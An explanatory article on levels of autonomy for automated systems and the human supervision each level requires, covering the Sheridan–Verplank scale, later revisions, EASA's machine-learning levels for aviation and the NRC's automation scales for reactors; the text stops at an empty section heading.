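# Levels of autonomy for automated systems and the supervision each level requires

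## What are a level of autonomy and a supervision regime?

A level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a task an automated system carries out without a person deciding or approving. Older literature uses "level of automation" to mean much the same thing, though some regulators now define "automation" and "autonomy" separately. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators, standards bodies and software companies use these grades to sort systems ranging from autopilots to AI agents, which are programs that work through a long task by operating other software. A rule can assign each level a supervision regime, which is the set of duties, powers, staffing and records it requires of the people around the system.

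Many of these schemes go back to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* for remotely operated underwater vehicles with robotic arms. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, nobody could then build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work, and the levels offered a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without one. The list was also a response to a popular belief of the time, described in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that a system was either automated or not.

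### One valve at ten levels

The table applies the ten levels to a simpler machine than a submarine, a controller in a chemical plant that reads the pressure in a tank and can open a vent valve. An operator sits in the control room. The pressure is rising, and there are four possible responses: open the valve fully, open it halfway, slow the pump that feeds the tank, or wait. The table uses the condensed wording that most later authors copy (the original table ran to three pages).

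| Level | Who proposes | Who decides | Who opens the valve | What the controller tells the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Nothing |
| 2 | Controller lists all four responses | Operator | Operator | The full list |
| 3 | Controller cuts the list to two | Operator | Operator | The short list |
| 4 | Controller recommends one | Operator | Operator | The recommendation |
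| 5 | Controller recommends one | Operator, by approving | Controller, after approval | The recommendation, before the valve moves |
| 6 | Controller | Controller, unless the operator vetoes in time | Controller, once the time has run out | The plan, before the valve moves |
| 7 | Controller | Controller | Controller | What it did, always |
| 8 | Controller | Controller | Controller | What it did, if the operator asks |
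| 9 | Controller | Controller | Controller | What it did, if its program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Controller | Controller | Controller | Nothing |

From level 7 upwards, the valve opens at the same moment and for the same reasons, and only the last column changes. So four of the ten levels differ only in reporting, which is easy to miss if one reads the level number as a measure of how much the machine does.

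Later schemes draw most on levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the controller acts by consent, which means it opens the valve only after a person approves. At level 6 it acts by exception, opening the valve unless a person stops it. If the operator has left the room, the valve therefore stays shut at level 5 but opens at level 6. Neither default is always safe, because a shut valve may burst the tank and an open one may release gas into the yard. Whoever chooses the level also chooses which of these risks to run when the operator is absent.

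Action by exception also depends on the length of the veto window, and the condensed wording of level 6 weakens that requirement. In the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version allows "a restricted time". Johnson and colleagues also point out that the original wording implies an operator who watches the whole time and has some means of stopping the machine, yet the table includes no stop function. A system with a three-second veto window on a screen that nobody is watching would be classified as level 6 but would operate in practice at level 7.

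The numbering changes between versions of the scale. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) restates the scale in nine levels. Approval is still level 5 and the veto is still level 6, but the computer ignoring the human is now level 9 instead of level 10. In PetroWiki, a reference work for the oil industry, level 2 means that the computer offers options only when the human asks for them. Scales outside this family vary more. *Automation framework* (Vajda, 2018) cites a 2016 review by Vagia and colleagues that collected 19 distinct levels from the literature, including "executes with human approval" and "executes if no human veto". Vajda reduces the levels to four. One of these ends with the system seeking confirmation and the next begins with the system acting and informing the user, which leaves out the veto.

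The title of the 1978 table also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", a qualification that most copies omit. Level 10 meant full autonomy over one such step, here the opening of one valve, and implied nothing about running the plant. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A spring-loaded relief valve is at level 10 because it opens at a set pressure without an operator's approval and without notifying anyone. No one would think of it as an autonomous system in any interesting sense. A level is therefore meaningful only when the task is also stated.

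### Four grades instead of one

The best-known revision is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. It grades each function separately. For the valve, acquiring information means reading the pressure, and analysis means working out that the tank will pass its limit in, say, four minutes. Deciding means choosing to open the valve halfway, and acting means turning it.

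Two plants can both be at level 5 on the single scale but differ in how they acquire and analyze information. In the older plant, the operator reads the dials, works out the trend and types the readings and trend into the controller, which recommends an opening and waits for approval. In the newer plant, sensors feed the controller directly, software makes the forecast, and the operator sees a recommendation with a button to approve it. The four-function model gives the older plant low grades for acquiring and analyzing information and the newer plant high grades for both. The two plants get the same grades for deciding and acting.

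The difference matters when a sensor sticks. The operator of the older plant has looked at the dial and may notice that the needle never moves. In the newer plant, the operator's only evidence comes through the faulty sensor, so they will probably approve whatever follows from it. Both plants satisfy a rule that requires human approval, but the approval works as a check only in the older one. The newer plant needs another safeguard, such as a second gauge that bypasses the controller, and the number "5" alone doesn't indicate that.

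If each of the four functions had ten grades, there would be 10,000 possible profiles, and no regulator is going to write 10,000 regimes. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, warn that splitting one hierarchy into several drifts towards describing every system as its own case, which leaves designers no general prediction to use. Johnson and colleagues object that grading the functions separately still leaves out how they depend on one another, which is what went wrong with the stuck sensor. A regulator who wants a handful of regimes has to compress the profile again, and so has to choose which function counts most.

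### Ability, permission and duty

The valve controllers at levels 5 and 6 may be the same device running the same code with one setting changed. Their capability, meaning what they are technically able to do, is identical, but they differ in authority, the power to decide without another party's approval. Johnson and colleagues find both ideas in the everyday word "autonomy", which can mean self-sufficiency (a robot vacuum cleaner does a room without help) or self-directedness, meaning freedom from outside control. A Mars rover lacks self-directedness because NASA engineers control it tightly. A machine can therefore be fully autonomous in the first sense and have no autonomy in the second.

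An organisation can write down a system's authority by breaking it into action rights. An action right is permission for a system to carry out a stated class of action under stated conditions, for instance "open the vent valve up to halfway, without approval, while the pressure is between 8 and 10 bar". An action class is a group of actions that the rule treats alike, in this case all openings up to halfway.

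The controller's rights and capabilities can differ. It may hold a right it cannot use, because the valve motor has failed, or, more worryingly, it may be able to do things it has no right to do. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) collects complaints from a special journal issue, including Naikar's argument that levels describe "who does what" and leave out "who can do what". A controller that has asked for approval every day for a year has consistently operated at level 5. But if it asks only because of a line of configuration that any software update could reset, it is still capable of acting at level 10. An interlock that blocks the motor until the operator turns a key takes away the capability along with the right.

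A system's level of autonomy is separate from the severity of its failures, although rules often handle the two together. The spring-loaded relief valve is at level 10 whether it releases hot water from a domestic boiler or poison from a chlorine tank. A controller at level 4 only gives advice, but bad advice about the chlorine tank can kill people if the operator follows it. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the consequences of a wrong action as a criterion for choosing a level, not as part of the level's definition.

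The supervision regime covers the human side. Engineers called the underlying activity supervisory control well before regulators took it up. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. Sheridan's *Automation* breaks the work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For the valve, that means setting the pressure limits, entering them, watching the readings, working out why one looks odd, taking over if necessary, and changing the limits after something goes wrong. A regime assigns this work to a supervisor, the person responsible for watching, approving or overriding the system. It also sets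 how many valves one supervisor may cover, what that person may override and what goes into the log.

Without such an allocation, a function can end up with no one performing it. Sheridan gives the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as an example of the problems automation modes can cause for a crew. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle then changed to a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three people watching noticed. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck the seawall. Either the pilots or the autothrottle could have held the speed. The accident report attributed the crash to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, but Sheridan adds that the design may have had more modes than a busy crew can follow, and he asks system developers for clear guidelines that allocate authority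 and responsibility.

### What a level does in a rule

A level describes a system in a design study, but a rule can use it to determine which duties apply. Under an invented rule for the chemical plant, a system at level 5 must have an operator at the panel and a log that records who approved each opening. At level 6, the alarm must reach the operator at least sixty seconds before the valve moves, with a stop button within reach. At level 7, the owner must test the controller against a set of simulated faults before switching it on, and an engineer must review the log every morning. The rule bans level 8 and above for tanks that hold toxic gas.

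The duties change in kind as the levels rise. At level 5, most of the safety comes from a person at the moment of action. At level 7, a person would intervene too late, so the rule has to rely on tests beforehand and logs afterwards. Some machines leave no alternative. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for human intervention, and calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use to compensate.

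Once duties depend on a level, owners have a reason to care which level they get. An owner who would rather not pay for fault tests will want the plant's controller to count as a 6. The rule therefore needs a test that separates each level from the next. Levels 5 and 6 are easy to tell apart, because an inspector can leave the prompt unanswered and see whether the valve moves. The lower levels are harder. At level 3 the controller cuts four responses to two, and it might drop "slow the pump". The operator then decides, but only between options that the controller picked. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when the party that fetches the options can filter them and the other party can't know what is missing. Leaving a prompt unanswered won't settle that, so someone has to look at what the controller left out and judge whether it mattered.

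### Objections to the ladder

Shneiderman thinks the list has done harm because it presents progress as a move along a single line from human control to computer control. This implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, and that designers should aim for full computer control. He thinks the four-function revision implies the same. He proposes two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control, and wants most designers to aim high on both. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make a more precise incision is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than a scalpel would. His example of the opposite is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe MCAS, and the pilots had no training in how to override it.

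Others share his view. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in 2012 that the levels were "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues suspect that this was because researchers applied a table about one decision to whole systems and teams.

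It is less clear how much of this counts against the original list. Sheridan and Verplank expected the need for good interaction between people and computers to grow as machines improved. The labels "low" and "high" often came from later authors who reprinted the table, and in 2014 Sheridan read the research as favouring some intermediate level. Using two axes also doesn't remove the question that a rule has to answer. Better displays, adjustable limits and a large red override would all give the valve operator more control, but the valve would still either open without approval or not. Shneiderman's objection is strong against levels as a goal for designers but much weaker against levels as a record of who may decide.

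Researchers in the field who defend the levels mostly do so modestly. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber concedes that the experimental results conflict but keeps the levels because they are handy and because designers should not discard them before they have a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about using it in design. Jamieson and Skraaning question how handy a model can be if it predicts operators' performance poorly, and they cite people who tried it. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their flight decks but gave them up because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system in ways that cannot be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker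 who had reviewed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

The discussion so far concerns design, but regulators also need levels to classify systems. Cummings, one of the critics in the special issue that Kaber reviewed, saw no other use for levels in design. Jamieson and Skraaning wonder how well levels can support regulation when they are an abstraction negotiated by stakeholders. The standard levels for driving automation, for example, leave out automatic emergency braking, although it takes control of the car's speed.

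## How does aviation grade AI systems?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, uses levels to classify AI systems. Classifying systems for a regulator is the one use that Cummings saw for levels. An AI system's level helps determine how much evidence its maker must supply before approval. The scheme appears in Issue 02 of the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (EASA, March 2024). It applies to cockpits, air traffic control, maintenance, training and airports.

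A concept paper shows companies seeking approval, whom EASA calls applicants, what the agency will probably ask of them. It isn't law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules don't cover well. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already using its first two concept papers this way in certification projects.

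### Six levels

EASA started from the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues and added authority, meaning the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The "end user" in the table is the person who works with the system during operations, such as a pilot or air traffic controller.

| Level | Name | Function given to the system | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
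| 1B | Human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

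From level 2A upwards, EASA's scheme relies mostly on four adjectives. EASA defines each by what the user can monitor and what they can override.

| Term | What the user can monitor | What the user can override |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | The system's tasks, with the ability to cross-check every decision | Every action |
| Supervised | The system's tasks, while user and system share a picture of the situation | Every action |
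| Safeguarded | The operation as a whole | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it |
| Non-supervised | Nothing, since no user takes part | Nothing |

The user has the same power to override a directed system (2A) and a supervised one (2B). However, the user can cross-check every decision only in a directed system, because a supervised system takes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence". At 3A, the user can override the system only in selected cases, but may go back to partial or full authority if events call for it and the operating plan allows it.

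EASA considers that the user remains accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2, as today. It expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to need separate treatment, and Issue 02 contains no guidance for approving Level 3 systems.

### The tests between levels

Level 1A covers any system that improves the information a person receives. The system may sort incoming messages, predict where another aircraft will be in two minutes, or merge several sources into one display. Level 1B begins when the system helps the user choose between courses of action. Two options are enough. In EASA's example, a pilot either accepts the radio frequency the system suggests or corrects it.

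*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise operational information (1A work) and compare options (1B work). Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Under EASA's tests, the system would count as 1B.

Under EASA's scheme, a system that presents only some of the possible alternatives, like the plant controller that drops an option from its list, is still at 1B. This makes the level easier to assign, since nobody has to judge whether the missing option mattered. But it also means that a pilot can be described as having "full" authority when choosing between two diversion airports after the software has discarded three others.

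A 2A system can make decisions and act on them automatically, whereas a 1B system only supports a person's decisions. EASA's example is an automatic landing. At decision height, the aircraft must either continue to the runway or go around (break off the landing and climb away). A 2A system can make that choice and carry it out. The pilot monitors it throughout and can go around even if the system has decided to land.

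Level 2A also includes systems that act on a decision the user has made. For example, an assistant might set up the aircraft for the approach once the pilot has decided on it. The level therefore covers both action by consent and action by exception. If the pilot does nothing, the approach assistant waits but the landing system lands. Both leave the user with "full" authority, although by EASA's own definition a landing system that continues without asking has some authority of its own. "Full" seems to mean that the pilot can overrule every decision, which is weaker than making every decision.

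EASA's levels are also hard to apply to systems that act after a person decides. The general description of Level 1 has the user implementing all actions. In a note to the boundary tests, however, EASA allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification, because the deciding factor at that level is that the system can't make decisions. If the pilot accepts a suggested frequency and the system then tunes the radio, this is still 1B under the note, but it could be 2A under the text on that level, which includes automatic implementation "even when the decision is taken by the end user". Reserving 2A for a longer course of actions, such as configuring the whole aircraft, might reconcile the two, but EASA doesn't say how long the course must be.

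At Level 2B, the system takes over some authority for decisions. It must also share situation awareness with the user and be able to reassign tasks in real time. EASA acknowledges in a note that AI systems have a representation of the situation, not awareness of it, but keeps the phrase for ease of reading. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and virtual co-pilot share goals, divide the tasks, and use natural language to change the plan.

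EASA defines the difference between 2A and 2B more exactly by distinguishing an allocation scheme from an allocation pattern. The scheme is the full set of tasks that either party could receive. The pattern is who has which task at a given moment. For example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might include flaps, thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. Its pattern might be limited to managing speed in the cruise, but also include the flaps, ailerons and attitude in the initial climb. The scheme is fixed at both levels. The designers also fix the pattern in advance at 2A, whereas it can change during the flight at 2B.

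An assessor can look for this in the design. If a table written before the flight assigns the tasks in each phase, the system is at 2A, and if the pilot and system can renegotiate the table during the flight, it has one feature of 2B. The requirement for shared awareness is harder to check.

EASA allows only the user or the system to hold a given task at any one time. In its example of a 2B descent, the system controls speed with throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. A clear allocation would address the kind of gap that opened on Asiana flight 214, provided the pilot and the system are both working from the current allocation, which is harder when it changes in flight.

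Levels 2B and 3A differ in how far the user can intervene. EASA calls the user's ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" of Level 2. At 3A, the user can override the system only where safety requires it. In EASA's example, one operator watches a fleet of drones and terminates the flight of a single drone after an alert, but has no part in ordinary decisions.

EASA describes this boundary in terms of the system's "high level of authority" and the user's "limited oversight", phrases that can be interpreted in different ways. The prerequisite is easier to check, because an inspector can go through the system's actions and ask whether the user has a way to stop each one. That check would establish that a control exists, but not whether a person looking after thirty drones could use it in time.

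Level 3B differs from 3A only in that no user takes part in the operation. EASA described this test in Issue 02 as provisional.

### Assigning the level

The applicant proposes the level and must justify it. Since a higher level can mean more work for the applicant, EASA sets several rules that limit how low the proposed level can be.

An applicant who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one. If parts or functions of a system fall under different levels, the whole system takes the highest. For example, a virtual co-pilot might suggest radio frequencies (1B), configure the aircraft once the pilot has decided on an approach (2A), and redistribute tasks during the flight (2B). The whole product is then 2B. An airline that never used the third function would still be operating a 2B system, because the level depends on the highest capability the system offers, not on how a particular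 operator uses it.

A different rule prevents the level from being set too high. The applicant must classify the system by the high-level tasks on which it interacts with the user, not by its smaller functions. For example, a neural network inside an automatic landing system might decide which pixels of a camera image show the runway, and by design nobody supervises that decision. Classified alone, the network would look like 3B, but the task that the pilot knows about, landing the aircraft, is at 2A. EASA's rule addresses Johnson and colleagues' objection about narrowly defined tasks by fixing the size of the task before anyone assigns a level.

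The boundary of the system is less settled. EASA asks the applicant to determine it, using the definition of a system that applies in the applicant's part of aviation. For equipment on board an aircraft, a system is a combination of related items that performs a function. In air traffic management, it also includes procedures and people. If an applicant presented the virtual co-pilot as two systems, one for the frequency suggestions and one for everything else, the first might get 1B. Whether EASA would accept the split depends on how separate the parts are, which is a matter of judgement.

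The level also stays the same throughout the operation. On an ordinary automation scale, a system's level can rise or fall as the flight changes phase or a component fails, but EASA wants a single level for the development process, where the assurance work happens before the system flies.

EASA's scheme grades only systems that contain machine learning. The applicant leaves out tasks that the human performs alone and tasks that belong to conventional subsystems. A conventional autopilot therefore has no AI level, however much of the flight it handles. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which followed fixed rules, would not have one either. Other certification requirements cover such software. An EASA level indicates how much authority an aircraft's machine-learning systems have, not how automated the aircraft is as a whole.

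### Criticality and the work that follows

The level is one of two inputs to the assurance work. The other is criticality, which reflects how bad the consequences of a failure could be. For airborne equipment, engineers express criticality as a development assurance level from A, for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for items whose failure would have no effect on safety. When it applies to a single piece of hardware or software, it is called an item development assurance level (IDAL). Air traffic systems have similar scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), on which 1 is the most demanding.

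Every applicant has to complete what EASA calls the trustworthiness analysis, which describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Three other blocks of work vary in depth with the AI level and the criticality:

- AI assurance covers the training data, the learning process, and the recordings that investigators and safety monitors will need later.
- Human factors work covers how the user and the system communicate, and whether the user gets an explanation in time to act on it.
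- Safety risk mitigation deals with whatever risk is left because nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour.

The applicant must list every type of user, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and state whether each cooperates or collaborates with the system. A concept of operations then describes how the users and the system will divide the work. It also sets the operational domain, including the weather and places in which the system may work, and must cover degraded modes, in which the system isn't performing as it should. These documents are part of the supervision regime, and the applicant prepares much of this material before choosing a level, because the level depends on the division of tasks in the concept of operations.

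Issue 02 also sets limits on criticality that no amount of assurance work can lift for the time being.

| Type of learning | What EASA will initially accept |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning, from labelled examples | No items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3 |
| Unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data | Only items at IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by trial and error | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |
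| Learning that continues in service | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |

EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with its own guidance, and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet. It also rules out a common way around them. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level because an independent item protects against its failure. EASA does not allow that reduction for items inside the machine-learning part of a system.

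These limits don't depend on the AI level. A display that shows pilots where the runway is in fog only informs them, so it is at 1A. But if a wrong picture could lead the crew to fly into the ground, its software might need IDAL A, in which case EASA would reject it. A 2B system whose learned components need only IDAL C would be within the limits. Some of EASA's own examples of Level 2 may exceed them. An automatic landing system can cause a catastrophe, so a version that relied on machine learning for the landing decision would probably be too critical to approve under Issue 02, unless conventional equipment handled the critical part.

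The first candidates for approval have been more modest. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first application could be runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, followed by traffic detection. Overrun systems warn a crew that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

### Level 0, Level 3 and credit for safety

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and addresses Level 3, which EASA (2026) described as enabling operations in which the user is present only remotely or not at all.

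The scale also gains a level at the bottom. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September, EASA (2026) described Level 0 as automated acquisition and analysis of information "without direct end-user interaction and without link to decision-making". An unofficial essay on the proposal, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mentions both conditions but separates Level 0 from Level 1 only by whether the system has direct contact with a user. The difference could matter for a program that cleans up altitude readings before they reach the pilot's display. The program has no direct contact with the pilot, so the contact test alone would put it at Level 0. But the pilot uses its output to make decisions, so EASA's fuller description would seem to exclude it from that level.

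According to the essay, Proposed Issue 03 has two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the AI in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Remote oversight depends on alerts. If a drone doesn't detect that its navigation has failed, the operator gets no alert and has no reason to intervene. An independent oversight system might catch that failure, which is an argument for delegating oversight to it. But independence is difficult to achieve if both systems rely on the same sensors or were trained on the same data, and delegation leaves no person to notice when both are wrong. Supervision then has to come from the people who tested the two systems beforehand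 and those who read the records afterwards.

Some people outside EASA want Level 3 rules to go further than technical approval. Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), gives the example of an air taxi with no pilot on board that has to choose a new route in mid-air. A calculation can produce the route, but Yi asks where the vehicle gets the authority to take it, and wants regulators to define that authority as well as certify the machine. EASA's levels partly define it, since they allow a 3A system to decide unless a person overrides it. They don't determine who pays for a bad choice or is held responsible for it. EASA's list of questions for authorities, in the conference paper, includes who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

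The "net safety benefit" proposal would affect assurance work most directly. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. According to the essay, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

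The best case for the reduction is a collision warning for small aircraft that have none today. If it misses another aircraft, the pilot is roughly as well off as they would have been without it, so demanding expensive proof may keep a useful device out of the cockpit. The case is weaker if pilots come to rely on the warning and look out of the window less, because a missed aircraft then leaves them worse off than before. The calculation of benefit has to include that change in behaviour, which is hard to measure before the device is in use. What the essay calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, may help. Even so, allowing the reduction is a notable shift from Issue 02, which ruled out reductions inside machine-learning components until there was more experience.

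### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data. The proposed rules therefore exclude systems that act without continuous supervision. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they also allow what EASA calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

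Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, which draws on the regulatory affairs team at the pilot-training company CAE, reports that the NPA still classifies systems by their level of authority, with the effect on safety as an additional criterion. It also reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority. This objection applies to Level 2B as well as Level 3, because a 2B system already makes some decisions itself. Under EASA's scheme, the pilot can always intervene at Level 2, but how reassuring that is depends on how much of a pilot's authority lies in making decisions rather than in being able to reverse them.

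Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, was also outstanding then. This is considerable work, since the regulations EASA lists in its terms of reference for the task include those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. Until EASA finishes, applicants have a concept paper, a draft of its successor and a draft rule.

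EASA doesn't treat a person's presence as sufficient in any of these. In the conference paper, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. It also proposes requiring more evidence for systems that people rely on more. A software tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it must be qualified if a safety-related activity depends on the output unchecked. Tools at the same level can therefore have different requirements. For example, two maintenance tools might both suggest where to look for corrosion, but only the one whose suggestions nobody checks would need qualification.

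The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, mainly distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. It has no scale of authority like EASA's. It also advises against describing AI in human terms and prefers to treat it as a tool, whereas EASA writes of cooperation, collaboration and teams.

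The two agencies are closer in practice than this suggests, because EASA's Issue 02 excludes systems that keep learning after approval. They differ more over a system like the virtual co-pilot, which EASA grades by how much authority it shares with the pilot. The FAA's distinction would put it in the same class as a frozen model that only sorts weather reports, leaving the differences in risk and in the pilot's role to the rest of the safety assessment. The FAA's approach avoids arguments over the boundary between 2A and 2B, but it gives regulators no grade to which they could attach a standard set of duties for the pilot.

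## How does nuclear regulation grade automation?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has published two scales of automation. Its staff use the older one to review control-room displays and controls, and the newer one classifies possible uses of AI. Separate regulations set the number of people who must supervise a reactor. For decades that number depended on how many reactors and control rooms a plant had, but since April 2026 a new set of regulations has offered different staffing requirements to plants that can stay safe without human action.

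### Reactor startup at five levels

O'Hara and Fleger (2020) set out the older scale in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, Revision 3). The scale's five levels are manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation.

According to the NRC, some new reactors divide startup into sequences and use operation by consent. The operator authorises the first sequence, and the automation performs it and stops. The operator checks the result and authorises the next one. Under operation by exception, the automation checks each sequence itself and continues to the next, stopping only if it meets something unexpected. The table extends this example to the other three levels, using the NRC's general description of each.

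| Level | Who carries out the startup | What the operator sees | What the operator may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The operator, at every step | The plant's instruments | Their own work |
| 2. Shared | Automation for some steps, the operator for others, such as opening a manual valve | Whose turn it is, what is finished, and when one side must wait for the other | The automated steps |
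| 3. By consent | Automation, one authorised sequence at a time | Tasks done and still to do, whether conditions allow the next sequence, and the options at each stop | The whole startup, by withholding approval or intervening |
| 4. By exception | Automation, moving from one sequence to the next | Progress and, after a pause, the reason for it and the options | The whole startup, by intervening or by refusing a critical decision |
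| 5. Autonomous | Automation, from beginning to end | How the automation is performing | Normally nothing |

One approval at level 3 can cover many actions. If the first sequence contains forty valve and pump movements, the operator consents once and the automation makes all forty. A designer who merged ten sequences into two would bring the plant close to operation by exception without changing its level.

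The NRC's "exception" also differs from the veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. At the NRC's level 4, the automation does routine work without announcing it, but it needs approval for critical decisions, and it pauses and calls the operator when something unexpected happens. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, match the NRC's level to one that works by veto, but the match is loose. If something unexpected happens while the operator is out of the room, the startup waits under the NRC's version, whereas under Choi and Kim's the next action goes ahead once the time window closes.

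Level 5 is a poor fit for reactor startup. The NRC describes a level 5 system as one that operators cannot normally disable, though they may start it by hand. But its guidelines also call for operators to be able to redirect, stop or take over any automation, unless the automation is mandatory or does something beyond human ability. People can start a reactor, so a reviewer would presumably expect a stop button even on a startup system that never needed operator approval. That system would fit neither level, since it would run too independently for level 4 but still give operators more control than level 5 allows.

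Much of the guidance concerns what operators need to see, because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. In the NRC's example, a tank is leaking, but as long as the automation can pump in water fast enough, the level stays correct and the operators may not know about the leak. When the pumps can no longer keep up, the operators have to work out quickly whether the tank or the automation has failed. The NRC therefore recommends displays that show the automation together with the pumps and valves it controls. It also suggests a colour-coded indicator of the automation's reliability, which would turn from green to yellow when conditions depart from those the designers planned for, and to red when operators should no longer rely on it.

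The level can change during operation when the operator chooses another one or the plant meets a preset condition. NRC reviewers use the level to check that the operator has the right information at each moment, so a fixed level like EASA's would not suit them.

### Why an automatic shutdown counts as automation

The reactor protection system fits level 5 better than startup does. It rapidly shuts down the reactor, an action called a scram, when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. It acts without operators' consent because they could not perform the task reliably in the time available. According to the NRC, their main role is to back up the automation if it fails or runs into difficulty.

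The protection system therefore has complete authority over one narrow action, but the NRC classes it as automation, not autonomy. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in May 2023 as NUREG-2261, defines automation as a system that acts on a specific task according to "pre-defined, prescriptive rules". In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines when the system acts and what it does.

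In a protection system, engineers fix both in advance, along with which instruments may trigger a scram in each mode of operation. When a boiling-water reactor is starting up, for example, monitors for intermediate power levels can trigger one. Once the reactor is in its normal running mode, the system bypasses those monitors and relies on monitors for higher power levels.

The NRC's distinction thus depends on where the decision rule came from, not on whether a person approves the action. The agency uses "autonomous" in two senses, so the protection system matches "autonomous operation" in the 2020 guidelines but is not autonomous under the 2023 definition. An advantage of the newer test is that an inspector can apply it from design records, which show whether an engineer wrote the rule or a training process produced it.

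Systems that combine trained models with fixed rules are harder to classify. For example, a trained model might estimate the temperature at the centre of the fuel, and a fixed rule might trigger an emergency shutdown when the estimate passes a limit. Training affects when this system acts, but an engineer chose the action. The definition of autonomy requires both the timing and the action to come from training, so the system doesn't meet it. The system isn't purely rule-based either, because if the model's estimate is too low, the rule will shut down the reactor too late or not at all.

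### AI levels that mix two tests

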